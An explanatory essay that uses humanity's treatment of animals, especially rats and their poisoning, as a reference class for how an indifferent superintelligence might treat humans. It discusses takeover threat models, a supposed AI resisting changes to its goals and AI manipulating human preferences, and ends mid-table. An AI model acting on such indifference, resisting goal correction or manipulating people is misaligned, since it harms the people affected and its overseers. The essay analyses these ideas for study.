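# How humans treat animals whose goals they understand, and what this shows about an indifferent superintelligence

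## Why people compare superintelligence with humanity's treatment of animals

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. None has existed yet, but people trying to predict how one would treat humans can look at the long record of how humans, who became far more capable than other species, have treated animals. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and they predict a new case from what usually happened in the old ones. Writers on AI have drawn both warnings and comfort from this record, sometimes from the treatment of the same animals.

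### Horses and dogs, then ants

The comparison predates the computer. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected that life to be comfortable. He wrote that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly, and that machines would do the same for people because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and help build new ones. His prediction depended on that need, but he allowed that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, and he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) repeats the hope of kind treatment in a fictional tract against machines, whose author thinks the real danger is that people will settle for a comfortable life under them.

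Modern writers more often choose the ant. In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking took questions on the website Reddit, and the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* reprints what he wrote: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He asked readers to imagine running a hydroelectric project with an anthill in the area to be flooded. The person in charge has nothing against ants, and the ants drown anyway. CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) picked out the same passage. Hawking meant it to prove something fairly narrow, that an AI could destroy people without hating them, as a side effect of a project that may even be a good one. (His dam was for green energy.)

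The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris also used ants as an example in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He said that people step over ants on the sidewalk and sometimes take pains not to harm them, but when people put up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". He wanted to show that once machines are much more competent than people, even a slight divergence between their goals and ours could be fatal. His example also shows that treating ants well can take little effort, and that such treatment is then weak evidence of how people will act when ants are in their way.

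### Gorillas, cars and chimpanzees

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the best-known ape version of the comparison the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the human line, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines with substantially greater intelligence. Russell and Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that gorillas "have essentially no control over their future". Russell was still using the argument in December 2025, in Steven Bartlett's interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

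The gorilla problem is about power, and kindness does not solve it. A gorilla in a well-run reserve with devoted wardens still faces it, because the wardens' government can close the reserve.

Later writers have used the horse to answer people who reason as Butler did. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the page, the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from a peak around 1910 after the car arrived. Some of the remaining horses still had work to do, and others had owners who loved them. The comparison is meant to show that usefulness protects an animal only until something more useful comes along. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares extends the comparison to cattle. He argues that people keep cows partly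 because they cannot yet turn the same matter into anything more useful, and that the cow population might also collapse once laboratories can grow meat.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has made a hopeful version of the comparison. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would build an AI to understand the universe. He said such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). UnHerd (2023) reported that he compared this with how humans treat chimpanzees, which they could exterminate but choose not to. "We're actually glad that they exist," he said (Techyes). The comparison is meant to show that a far more capable species can let a weaker one live simply because it prefers a world with that species in it.

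Musk repeated the argument in February 2026, after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that humans are curious about the universe but are not expanding the chimpanzees' range. Musk added that humans have made protected zones for chimpanzees. In the same interview, *Elon Musk*, Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best humans could hope for, and Musk replied that he thought Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilization. Yet in an earlier interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* reports, he had used the other primates as a warning. He said humans had pushed them into small corners of the world, into cages and zoos and jungles that amount to big cages, and "that's one possible outcome for us". Both descriptions are fair, because people let chimpanzees survive but also control where they live. Curiosity does not settle whether the protection or the confinement matters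 more, since a curious species builds laboratories as well as reserves.

### What it means to understand an animal and to give way to it

These comparisons mix up several things. An agent is indifferent to another creature if it gives that creature's interests no weight of their own, for or against. Hawking's dam builder is indifferent to ants in this sense; a person who goes out of the way to spare one is not, quite. (Whether a very intelligent agent could stay indifferent is a separate dispute, over the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.)

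Here, understanding an animal means being able to predict what it seeks and avoids well enough to act on the prediction. This doesn't require sympathy, so a poacher who knows where elephants drink understands elephants in this sense. Accommodation means changing one's own conduct so that another creature can get more of what it wants.

A little arithmetic shows how the terms fit together. Let B be what the animal gains if a person gives way, w the weight the person puts on that gain, R whatever the person gets in return, and C the cost of giving way. The person accommodates the animal when

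wB + R > C.

Learning more about the animal gives a better estimate of B. For an indifferent agent w is zero, so B doesn't affect its decision, and it accommodates the animal only when R > C. Understanding the animal can still change R and C. The agent may find a way to give the animal what it wants using fewer resources, or a more profitable way to use the animal, which would increase what the agent gives up by leaving it alone.

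### Three claims about understanding

On the most hopeful view, understanding makes accommodation likely because it raises w. Someone who understands what a hen or a whale wants begins to care whether the animal gets it. If so, people should treat well-understood animals better than poorly understood ones at the same cost. Treatment should also improve in the years after a discovery about what an animal wants, even if the animal is ugly or useless.

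Others hold that understanding an animal makes no difference to how people treat it. On this view, treatment depends on prices, customs and tastes, and new discoveries about animals change it little. People could understand dogs and pigs equally well and still keep them in entirely different conditions for generations.

The most pessimistic claim is that understanding animals mainly makes exploiting them more efficient, because people who know what an animal seeks know how to bait a trap for it. If so, new findings should be applied early in baits, feeds and housing, output per animal should rise afterwards, and some of the best-understood species should be among the most heavily exploited. In *Human Compatible*, Russell applies this reasoning to AI. The algorithms that choose social media posts cannot reason about people at all, he writes, yet they already change what users want in ways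 that get more clicks. A machine that understood human psychology much better should be able to steer people more easily, bit by bit, toward whatever serves its own objective.

All three claims could be true, each of different people. A study of nesting can help a farmer who already cares about hens build them a better barn, or help a neighbor who doesn't care fit more hens into the old one. So a mixed record would not refute any of the claims outright. The cases most relevant to forecasting an indifferent AI are those in which people started with no concern for the animal and then learned a great deal about it.

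### Grades of accommodation

"Treated well" is too vague for comparing how people treat mice and whales, so a scale helps. A homeowner who hears mice in her kitchen might read that they run along walls, avoid open floor and love peanut butter. She could then do any of the following.

| Grade | Use of the knowledge | The homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores it or turns it against the animal | Lays glue boards along the wall, with peanut butter on them |
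| 1 | Pursues the same end with less suffering | Puts snap traps in the same places, because they kill faster |
| 2 | Accommodates the animal where that is cheap | Blocks the hole, stores food in jars and leaves the mice alone in the garden |
| 3 | Accommodates the animal at real cost | Gives up her shed for the winter so that the mice can nest there |

She knows exactly as much about mice in the last row as in the first.

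Grade 1 is awkward because it serves one of the mouse's goals but not another. The mouse suffers less of the pain it tries to avoid, but it also wants to go on living, and it still dies. Grade 2 is weaker evidence of concern than it looks, because a homeowner who cared nothing for mice might block the hole just to avoid having to trap them. Grade 3 is the hardest to explain unless people give some weight to the animal's interests.

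### Four rival explanations

Even the loss of the shed might have nothing to do with what the homeowner read, since she may always have been fond of mice. Every case of good or bad treatment needs to be checked against four other explanations before it is attributed to understanding.

The most obvious factor is how much people must give up to spare an animal. This is the only thing that changes between Harris's two scenes, in which the same people, with the same knowledge of ants, spare them on the sidewalk and kill them on the building site. It matters in the AI debate too. The researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that sparing humanity would take so few resources that even a tiny amount of caring could be enough.

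The horses Butler saw in the stables of the 1860s were treated well because they were useful, and much of what happened to horses after 1910 happened because they had become less useful. Similarly, a farmer who gives hens more room because they then lay more eggs doesn't do it out of care for them, and will stop once it is no longer profitable.

Affection explains why people kept many horses that were no longer useful, and why Musk is glad that chimpanzees exist. Its effect is easy to confuse with that of understanding, since both raise w. But people grow fond of a species for its looks, its company or its place in their childhood, often while knowing very little about what it wants. If they were fond of a species before they understood it, their understanding did not cause them to treat it well.

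The last explanation is the animal's power to resist. An animal that can hurt people or spoil their plans may get a truce that a harmless one would not, but people may also try to exterminate it. Soares expects a superintelligence to try to exterminate humans, because people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them. Resistance has to be strong enough to deter an attack, and he thinks humanity's would only be strong enough to make humans a nuisance worth removing.

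A clean test of whether understanding an animal changes how people treat it would be a case in which they learned a lot about the animal while cost, usefulness, affection and resistance stayed about the same. Such cases are scarce because discoveries tend to coincide with other changes, such as a cheaper substitute or growing public affection.

### Why ants are a poor test

By this standard, the most famous comparison provides almost no evidence, though it may still be useful as a warning. The dam builder hardly knows what the ants want, so he is not overruling goals he understands. In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether the intelligent agent is the single ant or the whole colony, since individual ants seem to have no instinct for self-preservation apart from the colony's and will attack invaders even when they are likely to die. It is also in doubt whether an ant is sentient, meaning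 able to have experiences that feel good or bad. People know some of its habits, such as carrying sugar home to the nest, which is why poison bait works. But they cannot tell an ant to move or ask what it would want in return. Katja Grace, who writes on AI risk, has argued that this inability to communicate is a large part of why people do not trade with ants.

When people treat ants badly, ignorance of what ants want explains it about as well as indifference does. A superintelligence would not have the excuse of ignorance, because it could read what humans have written about their wishes and could also ask them.

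Rats, hens, whales and apes are better tests of how people treat animals whose goals they understand. Scientists have worked with rats for generations, and field researchers have followed individual whales and apes for years. With hens, scientists can run preference tests, which measure what an animal wants by letting it choose between options or work for one. It also helps that people regard and use the four differently. They dislike rats in the house but value them in the laboratory, eat hens by the billion, once hunted whales for oil but now pay to watch them, and see something of themselves in apes. Hens may be the hardest case for anyone who expects people to accommodate the goals they understand. Researchers can measure how hard a hen will push at a door to reach a nest, so an industry that doesn't provide nests can't claim that nobody knew hens wanted them.

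## Arguments about whether understanding a creature leads to caring about it

Someone who learns that hens want nests may start to care whether the hens get them. Philosophers disagree about why. Some think that reasoning about another creature's interests can itself make a person care about them. Others think that knowledge only directs concern the person already had. Most people already have some sympathy, so both views often predict the same behavior in humans, but they make different predictions about a mind that starts with no concern, such as an indifferent AI.

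### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) compared reasoning to an escalator that leads up and out of sight. The people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks did not know this would lead to square roots and calculus. Singer thinks ethics grew in a similar way out of habits that humans share with other social animals, such as helping kin and returning favors. His argument has five steps.

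1. People who live in groups and can talk have to justify their conduct to one another. If a woman says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers, the others will ask what the difference is.
2. The group will accept only a reason that doesn't depend on who is speaking. "It benefits me" fails. "I am a great warrior" might pass, but then it holds for every equally great warrior.
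3. Anyone who argues like this must treat their own interests as one set among many, no more important than similar interests of other people.
4. If "it benefits me" is no justification within a tribe, "it benefits my tribe" is no justification between tribes.
5. Species is as arbitrary a boundary as tribe or race, so equal consideration should extend to every creature that can feel pleasure or pain.

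The last step gives equal weight to similar interests, above all the interest in avoiding pain. It doesn't make a mouse's life equal to a human's, since humans have interests that mice lack, such as an interest in ideas or in plans for the future.

As evidence that people have come to care about wider groups, Singer cites Plato, who wanted Greeks to stop enslaving other Greeks (but not foreigners), and revolutionary France, which let foreigners inherit property in 1790. He also cites versions of the golden rule in Jewish, Confucian and Indian writings. The anthropologist Edward Westermarck had explained the same trend by saying that sympathy spread as communities grew, and Singer accepts this as part of the explanation. But he thinks reasoning also contributed, because natural selection should have eliminated a mere feeling of benevolence toward strangers who can't repay it, but not the ability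 to reason, which is too useful. Singer thinks that seeing the case for wider concern is part of that ability.

If Singer is right, a superintelligence would see the case too, but it might not act on it. He observed that 94 percent of people in Britain did not give blood, and that many of them surely reasoned as well as the donors did. He also granted that reason cannot produce action without some desire. He relied on people's desire to avoid the discomfort of being inconsistent, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. But people can also relieve that discomfort by adopting an implausible belief that removes the conflict, or by losing interest in the subject. Or they can argue impartially in public while privately looking after themselves, which is hypocritical but consistent. Singer thought few people would live like that because their sympathies and their ties to a community would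 make it unpleasant.

So the argument depends not only on intelligence but also on a group that demands justifications, a dislike of inconsistency, and enough fellow feeling to make hypocrisy uncomfortable. Singer expected impartial standards to develop among rational, social beings even in a remote galaxy, but a single superintelligence far stronger than everyone else might not be social in the relevant way. The difficulty already arises with hens, which cannot ask the farmer for his reasons, so another human has to ask.

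In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer withdrew part of the argument. He now said that "my interests are one set among many" describes the world, but "and no more important than the others" is a value judgment that he had not shown to be true. He had become more open to a view he rejected in 1981, that there are objective truths about what people have reason to do.

### What moral realism would have to show

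Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. To get from realism to a superintelligence that cares about humans, or to humans who care about hens, one needs all of the following:

- It is a moral truth that the suffering of weaker creatures matters.
- A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover this truth.
- Discovering it would give that mind some motive to act on it.
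- The motive would be strong enough to beat its other motives.

In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) argues for the discovery premise by comparing ethics with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial will all accept a correct proof, and if moral truths are like that, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree about them. She also stresses that recognizing an obligation doesn't force anyone to meet it, since people can break moral laws but not physical ones. Yet she concludes that, if there are moral truths and the AI is a genuine agent, it will depart from human values only where humans are wrong about those truths. This doesn't follow, because by her own account an agent free enough to be moral can also see what is right and do something else.

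Some realists give up the premise about motives. Derek Parfit, whose work prompted Singer's change of mind, held that whether a belief gives someone a reason to act is a question about values, and whether it moves them is a question about psychology. Singer gives the example of a man who feels a toothache coming on just before a month on an island with no dentist, and who has a reason to see a dentist today even if he has no desire to. Singer asks whether objective reasons are then a Pyrrhic victory, since people can have excellent reasons to give to the poor and still not give. Such reasons may be enough for a theory of ethics, but they are not enough to predict what an AI will do. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, accordingly treats the ability to work out what is right and the intention to do it as separate capacities, either of which an AI might lack.

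In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to show that a superintelligence would care about others, without relying on moral facts. He argues that nobody can write out a complicated goal in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or objects too flimsy to hold paper. An AI would therefore have to learn what its goal is, and Petersen thinks it could do so only by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. Such an AI would also plan for its future selves. Because software can be copied and altered at will, there is no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, or between its past selves and the people who designed it. So it should take its designers' purposes into account, and then everyone else's, since there is no sharp line between the designers and other people either. Petersen says that fitting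 all those goals together is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen gives this argument about a 30 percent chance of being right. He concedes that it would not cover an AI whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly. He also mentions Allan Gibbard's example of an entirely coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. I would add contraception, which Singer discusses for another purpose, though only as a loose parallel, because evolution has no intentions. People learn that their sexual desires evolved for reproduction and still use contraception without feeling any incoherence. Learning where our goals came from does not oblige us to adopt the goals of whatever produced them.

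### Hume on reason and desire

The opposing tradition goes back to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), which divides reasoning into two kinds: working out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and tracing causes and effects. Hume argues that neither kind alone gives anyone a motive. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and without that desire the total would not lead him to do anything. Learning that one thing causes another, he says, can't concern us "if both the causes and effects be indifferent to us".

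Hume argues that desires cannot be true or false, because they don't represent anything. A desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that won't work. In his view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on their finger has made no mistake in reasoning.

On Hume's view, learning can still change how people behave. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it once he learns that it isn't. In the same way, a cook who hates causing pain may stop boiling lobsters alive on learning that they probably feel it. The new fact changes what the cook does because the cook already hated causing pain, so in the notation used earlier, the cook's w was above zero from the start.

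Hume also had an explanation for why reason can seem to motivate people. He thought benevolence and kindness to children were "calm" desires, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. This makes his theory hard to refute by observing people, because whenever an argument seems to create concern for animals where there was none, a follower of Hume can reply that a calm desire was already there.

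### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied a similar idea to AI and called it the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argued that even a superintelligence could, in principle, have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Its mind might even be so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs and desires. Bostrom makes a similar point about moral facts that would motivate everyone who fully understood them. Understanding them might require a special faculty, and an agent without it could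 still be superb at planning.

All this makes the orthogonality thesis hard to refute, largely because it claims only that certain minds are possible. Recent critics tend to attack the larger claim that people are likely to build such minds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it highly unrealistic to imagine a superintelligence turning the Earth into paperclips, because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports that modern language models agree closely with humans about what an AI or robot should do in scenes from science fiction, and far less with the machines in those scenes. The paper takes this as evidence against orthogonality. But developers train these models on human writing and then reward them for answers that people approve of, so the agreement could come from the training rather than from intelligence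 itself. An agent could also understand what most people would answer, and give that answer, without caring about anyone in the story.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, who writes on AI risk, made the best-known version of this point in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering people who thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be safe because it would also understand what its makers meant. Bensinger agreed that it would be clever enough to understand. He argued that a superintelligence told to fulfill someone's values might understand those values better than the person did, but would act on them only if doing so was already among its goals.

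His explanation is that programmers have to give the AI its goals at the start, when neither they nor it can specify precisely what humans value. By the time it is intelligent enough to work that out, it is already pursuing the goals they wrote. It could rewrite itself to be friendly, but its existing goals would give it no reason to.

Critics object that Bensinger's essay describes a programmer writing goals by hand, and nobody builds language models that way. As Sekatskaya explains, engineers write the training procedure, and the model's concepts and rules emerge from repeated small adjustments to its internal numbers. Developers have also had a model use its understanding of written ethical principles to criticize and revise its answers, then trained it on the results, so understanding can help shape a system's goals before it becomes very powerful. On this view, the essay shows at most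 that an AI might know and not care, and doesn't support the claim that one probably would. Some of Bensinger's defenders say that critics have misread him, and that he was really worried about an AI that cares too much about the exact goal it was given.

The critics are right that the essay cannot show how likely the bad outcome is for a trained system. But they have not revived the argument Bensinger was attacking, because when developers use a model's understanding of ethics to change its goals, the change comes from the training, not from the understanding alone. Christiano and Soares disagree partly about whether training can leave an AI with at least a little concern for people.

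### Knowing a feeling and being moved by it

Psychologists similarly divide empathy into cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another creature feels, and affective empathy, which is being moved by it. A torturer needs cognitive empathy, because he has to know what hurts. The usual evidence that people can have cognitive empathy without much affective empathy comes from psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and lack of remorse. People with strong psychopathic traits can often tell what others feel well enough to manipulate them, but are largely unmoved by others' distress. The separation isn't complete, since some of them are also worse than average at recognizing emotions.

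In ordinary people, understanding others and caring about them tend to go together. Singer cites studies in which children who were better at imagining themselves in another's position were also more generous than their peers. He admits that the wider evidence is mixed and that a few studies found no link between moral reasoning and helping. Even a strong link would not show that understanding produces kindness, because most children can both understand what others feel and share those feelings. Perhaps seeing another child's point of view only triggers a sympathy they already have.

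Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. Anyone who cares about babies now would refuse it, even for a reward. She hopes that an AI that had made concern for humans its own would likewise refuse to delete that concern. But Bostrom argues that an agent normally has reason to protect its present goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. By that reasoning, an indifferent superintelligence would refuse a pill that made it compassionate, even though it would understand exactly what the pill did.

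### Shallow knowledge, bias or indifference

People know a lot about what hens want and keep them in cages anyway, which seems to count against the view that understanding leads to caring. A realist has two good replies. Perhaps people's understanding is shallow, and they can predict that a hen will push through a heavy door to reach a nest without grasping what it is like for her to have no nest. Or perhaps they understand well enough but are biased, because they like eggs and eggs are cheap. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes a similar defense of Singer's demands on the rich, that people resist them out of self-interest and have no good reason to. Experimental evidence also suggests that people play down the minds of animals they expect to eat.

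These replies make different predictions, both from each other and from Hume's view.

| What one might find | Knowledge is too shallow | People are biased by interest | Knowledge never motivates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who know a species best treat it no better than others do, at the same cost | Counts against | Fits if they profit from it | Fits |
| People with nothing at stake learn about an unappealing animal and start making sacrifices for it | Fits | Fits | Fits only if they had some sympathy already |
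| People with nothing at stake accept that an animal is suffering and remain unmoved | Fits only if they still don't really understand | Counts against | Fits |

Some people reply that experts who don't care about the creature they study have only shallow knowledge of it. This reply is worth testing only if its defenders say in advance how much understanding is enough. Otherwise they can dismiss any expert who doesn't care as someone who never really understood. If real understanding includes caring, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help us predict what a superintelligence would do with its knowledge.

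Evidence that people are biased against believing a pig has a mind is consistent with both the realist's view and Hume's. If people have to talk themselves out of the belief, it must move them to some degree. The realist can attribute this to the belief itself, while Hume can attribute it to ordinary sympathy, which conflicts with their wish to eat pork. Separating the two views would require people with very little affective empathy, nothing to gain from the animal and a thorough knowledge of what it feels. If such people reliably began to make sacrifices for the animal, that would be evidence against Hume's view.

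The appeal to bias is also less reassuring about AI than it first seems. A superintelligence would have no taste for eggs, but it might want the land and energy that humans use, which would give it a stake in the matter, as a farmer has.

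## Historical evidence from pest control

People have studied some animals for centuries mainly to kill them. If understanding an animal mostly helps people exploit or destroy it, that should be easiest to see in pest control. The record is fullest for rats. Rat-catchers in the 1700s and chemists in the 2020s worked on the same problem, rats' caution about what they eat.

### Cunning vermin

Early modern English writers thought rats were clever. In *Imagining Vermin in Early Modern England*, the historian Mary Fissell (1999) studied the cheap handbooks that taught households how to kill them. In a passage that Nebolsin (2022) quotes in *Animal Rationality in Ms. Fr. 640*, Fissell explains that vermin-killing, conjuring tricks and recipes for preserving pears all worked by deception. The conjuror fooled the audience, the cook fooled the natural process of decay, and killing vermin "required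 fooling the animals". Someone who plans to fool a rat assumes that it has expectations.

The handbooks also called vermin greedy, as did Shakespeare. The Folger Shakespeare Library's *Wild Things* (2020) cites a speech in *Measure for Measure* that compares people's inability to resist sin to a rat's urge to eat poison. Fissell, following the animal researcher James Serpell, thinks such insults helped people justify the killing. If so, some people felt uneasy about killing rats and coped by thinking worse of them. But farmers who had lost grain to rats could easily have insulted them without feeling any guilt.

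Robert Smith's *The universal directory for taking alive and destroying rats*, whose third edition appeared in 1786, shows how much a professional knew about rats. Smith had been rat-catcher to Princess Amelia, and he promised readers an account of vermin's "wonderful wilyness and sagacity". He placed traps near the rats' holes but propped them so that they couldn't close. He put corn and chaff inside, and straw at each end, because rats like to come and go unseen. He never washed a trap, since rats enter more confidently where other rats have been. He fed the rats every night, because disappointed rats look for food elsewhere, and sometimes a week passed before any would go in. He set the traps only when the rats were eating boldly. He once caught 72 rats in a night this way.

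Smith also used his knowledge that foxes feel pain to work out what they do. He rejected the popular belief that a trapped fox bites through its leg above the jaws of the trap, reasoning that this would cause the fox "inconceivable pain and agony". He thought the fox breaks its leg while struggling and gnaws off only the part below the break, once it has gone numb. Knowing that foxes feel pain didn't make him any less willing to trap them, and he went on to explain how to poison those that had escaped on three legs.

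### Rat science in Britain

Karen Sayer's *The 'modern' management of rats* (2017) describes how the British government took up rat control between about 1910 and 1970. Outbreaks of plague in rural Suffolk, which killed sixteen people between 1906 and 1918, made country rats a national concern. An Act of 1919 then required people to clear rats from their property or pay a fine of up to five pounds. While arguing for such a law, Lord Aberconway told the House of Lords that anyone walking along a hedgerow by day would hear rats squealing at every step. He called this "the conversation of the rat," but still wanted the rats destroyed.

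The Ministry of Agriculture set up a rat laboratory in London and attached a small factory with a dough machine, an oven and a biscuit cutter. Its chemists wanted a bait that rats would like and that would kill them without harming other animals. Sayer argues that much of this new science restated what rat-catchers had long known, because scientists and rat-catchers had both learned it by watching rats.

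The best-known wartime discovery supports her. In 1939 the ecologists Dennis Chitty and Charles Elton, at Oxford's Bureau of Animal Population, began to study how rats feed on poisoned bait. *History, Rats, Fleas, and Opossums. II* (Anstead, 2020) credits their work with the principle of pre-baiting, putting out harmless food until the rats are used to it before adding the poison. Smith had done much the same with traps more than 150 years earlier. The Oxford group added systematic trials and a three-volume manual, and the state added a workforce. By 1952 the ministry employed 1,104 people to catch rats in England and Wales.

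Elton applied the same approach to cats. He found that they could keep farm buildings free of rats, but only after poison had removed the rats already living there. Unlike an established colony, newly arrived rats did not know the hiding places. He advised farmers to give the cats enough milk to keep them at home, but not so much that they lost interest in hunting.

In the United States, the biologist Curt Richter noticed that a chemical he was using in taste research was toxic to rats, though they did not readily eat it. DuPont made 200 related compounds, and Richter chose the one most suitable as a poison. Between May 1943 and August 1945 his team treated 6,960 city blocks in Baltimore, and he estimated that more than a million rats died. People ran such campaigns because rats ate scarce food in wartime and carried the fleas that spread typhus. Anstead reports 5,401 American cases of flea-borne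 typhus in 1944.

### Why the best rat poisons are slow

Rats distrust unfamiliar food and tend to eat only a little of it at first. If a rat feels ill within the next few hours, it avoids that food afterwards. Pest controllers call this bait shyness. Pre-baiting overcomes the initial distrust by letting the rat eat safely from the same place for days. But if the rat then eats too little of a fast poison to die, it will still learn to avoid the bait once it has fallen ill and recovered.

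Norbormide, discovered in 1964, shows how much this matters. It kills rats but is almost harmless to most other species. However, as Fusi, Saponara and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Enigma of Norbormide, a Rattus-Selective Toxicant*, symptoms begin about ten minutes after a rat eats it. Rats in the field probably stopped eating before they had taken a fatal dose, and use of the poison dwindled in the 1970s. Chemists have since tried to delay its effects. They put it in gelatin capsules, then added a coating of shellac, but rats could release the poison by chewing. One recent version stays inactive until the rat's body converts it into the poison.

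Anticoagulants, which stop blood from clotting, did not need this kind of adjustment. In 1933 a farmer brought the biochemist Karl Paul Link some spoiled clover hay that had made his cattle bleed. Link's team at the University of Wisconsin later developed warfarin from what they learned about the hay, and it went on sale as a rat poison in 1948. Rached, Moriceau and colleagues (2020) describe the mechanism in *Biomarkers Potency to Monitor Non-target Fauna Poisoning by Anticoagulant Rodenticides*:

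1. The liver needs vitamin K to activate several of the proteins that make blood clot.
2. Food often supplies too little vitamin K, so the body recycles what it has.
3. The poison blocks the enzyme that does the recycling, and the liver stops producing working clotting proteins.
4. The proteins already in the blood run down, and the rat begins to bleed uncontrollably.

Rached and colleagues attribute the effectiveness of these poisons to the delay, because rats don't connect the illness with the bait.

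A rough calculation shows how large the margin is. Let L be a fatal dose, r the amount of poison a rat eats per hour, and t the number of hours before it feels ill. The poison will kill a wary rat only if

rt ≥ L.

Brodifacoum is a newer anticoagulant that also works on many rats resistant to warfarin. Rached and colleagues put the dose that kills half of all rats at 0.27 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Klemann, Walther and colleagues (2023), in *The stop-feed effect of cholecalciferol (vitamin D3) and the efficacy of brodifacoum*, tested a bait of which about 3 to 5 grams would give a 250-gram rat this dose. In their laboratory, rats of that size would have eaten nearly 19 grams of a similar unpoisoned bait in a day. A rat could therefore eat four to seven such doses in one day, and the first symptoms take several days to appear.

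### What the delay does to the rat

Rached and colleagues say that poisoned rodents may die two to six days after eating the bait. Other estimates, counted from the first mouthful, range from four to eleven days. Toward the end, the rat hides and hardly moves. Bleeding into closed spaces such as the gut or skull probably causes severe pain, and bleeding into the lungs can leave the animal short of breath.

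*The Humaneness of Rodent Pest Control* (Mason and Littin, 2003) compares rodent control methods used in Britain and the United States, partly using the experiences of people who had been poisoned by the same substances. Mason and Littin concluded that anticoagulants cause distress, disability or pain, generally over several days. They judged cyanide and well-designed snap traps relatively humane because these usually kill quickly. Improve Veterinary Practice's *Study reveals common methods of rat control often fail to consider animal welfare impacts* reports that an Oxford-led study also put anticoagulants among the worst methods for rats' welfare.

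Pest controllers chose anticoagulants so that rats would keep eating the bait. A poison that allows this also kills slowly, and the rats' days of suffering were a side effect they did not seek. This resembles Hawking's example of a dam that floods an anthill, except that pest controllers knew a great deal about the animals they were killing and used that knowledge to choose their method.

Faster poisons are possible. *Evaluation of a novel rodenticide* describes a trial in which a poison that prevents the blood from carrying oxygen killed female rats in 67 minutes on average and males in about six hours, without obvious signs of pain or distress. But outside the laboratory, rats would have to eat a fatal dose of such a poison before they felt ill. Norbormide failed because rats felt ill before they had eaten enough to kill them.

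Anticoagulants have stayed in use mostly because they suit people and their pets. They work at low concentrations, and vitamin K is a safe and common antidote. The delayed effect that keeps a rat eating the bait also gives a dog's owner time to reach a vet. Dogs made up about 83 percent of the anticoagulant cases reported to one French veterinary poison center. Alternatives have also become scarce. Several other rat poisons were withdrawn from the British market, and Klemann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were virtually no other chemicals for controlling brown rats, apart from a recently approved form of vitamin D. On the four German farms where they tried brodifacoum baits, rat activity fell by more than 90 percent, even though almost four-fifths of the rats tested carried a gene for resistance to anticoagulants.

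People have changed how they use these poisons to protect other animals. Since 2013, European Union rules have required bait stations, at least for professional users, to keep larger animals away from the bait. Klemann and colleagues added a little vitamin D to their bait because it makes rats stop eating after about two days. The bait killed as many rats as before, but they ate almost half as much poison, which should leave less of it in their bodies to harm the foxes and owls that eat them.

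This treatment of rats is grade 0 on the scale of accommodation, because people used their knowledge of rats against them. Snap traps kill faster and would have been grade 1, but someone has to set and check them. Rats got the closest thing to a concession by becoming resistant to poison. Warfarin-resistant rats had spread through Britain by the 1970s, and surveys suggest that rat numbers then stayed about level into the 1990s. Sayer notes that officials began to talk about "control" instead of "destruction", almost as if they had accepted that some rats would always be there.

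### Flies that mate once

The screwworm fly lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae eat the living flesh. An untreated cow can die within two weeks. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, realized in the 1930s that sterile males could be used to get rid of the species, because a female usually mates only once and none of her eggs will hatch if her mate is sterile. His colleague Raymond Bushland later showed that radiation could sterilize male flies without stopping them from mating.

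Suppose there are N fertile males and as many females, and each fertile pair just replaces itself. If S sterile males compete equally for mates, the number of fertile males in the next generation is

N × N / (N + S).

Knipling worked through an example with a million fertile males and two million sterile ones released in each generation.

| Generation | Fertile males | Sterile males per fertile male | Females that mate with a sterile male |
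|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 66.7% |
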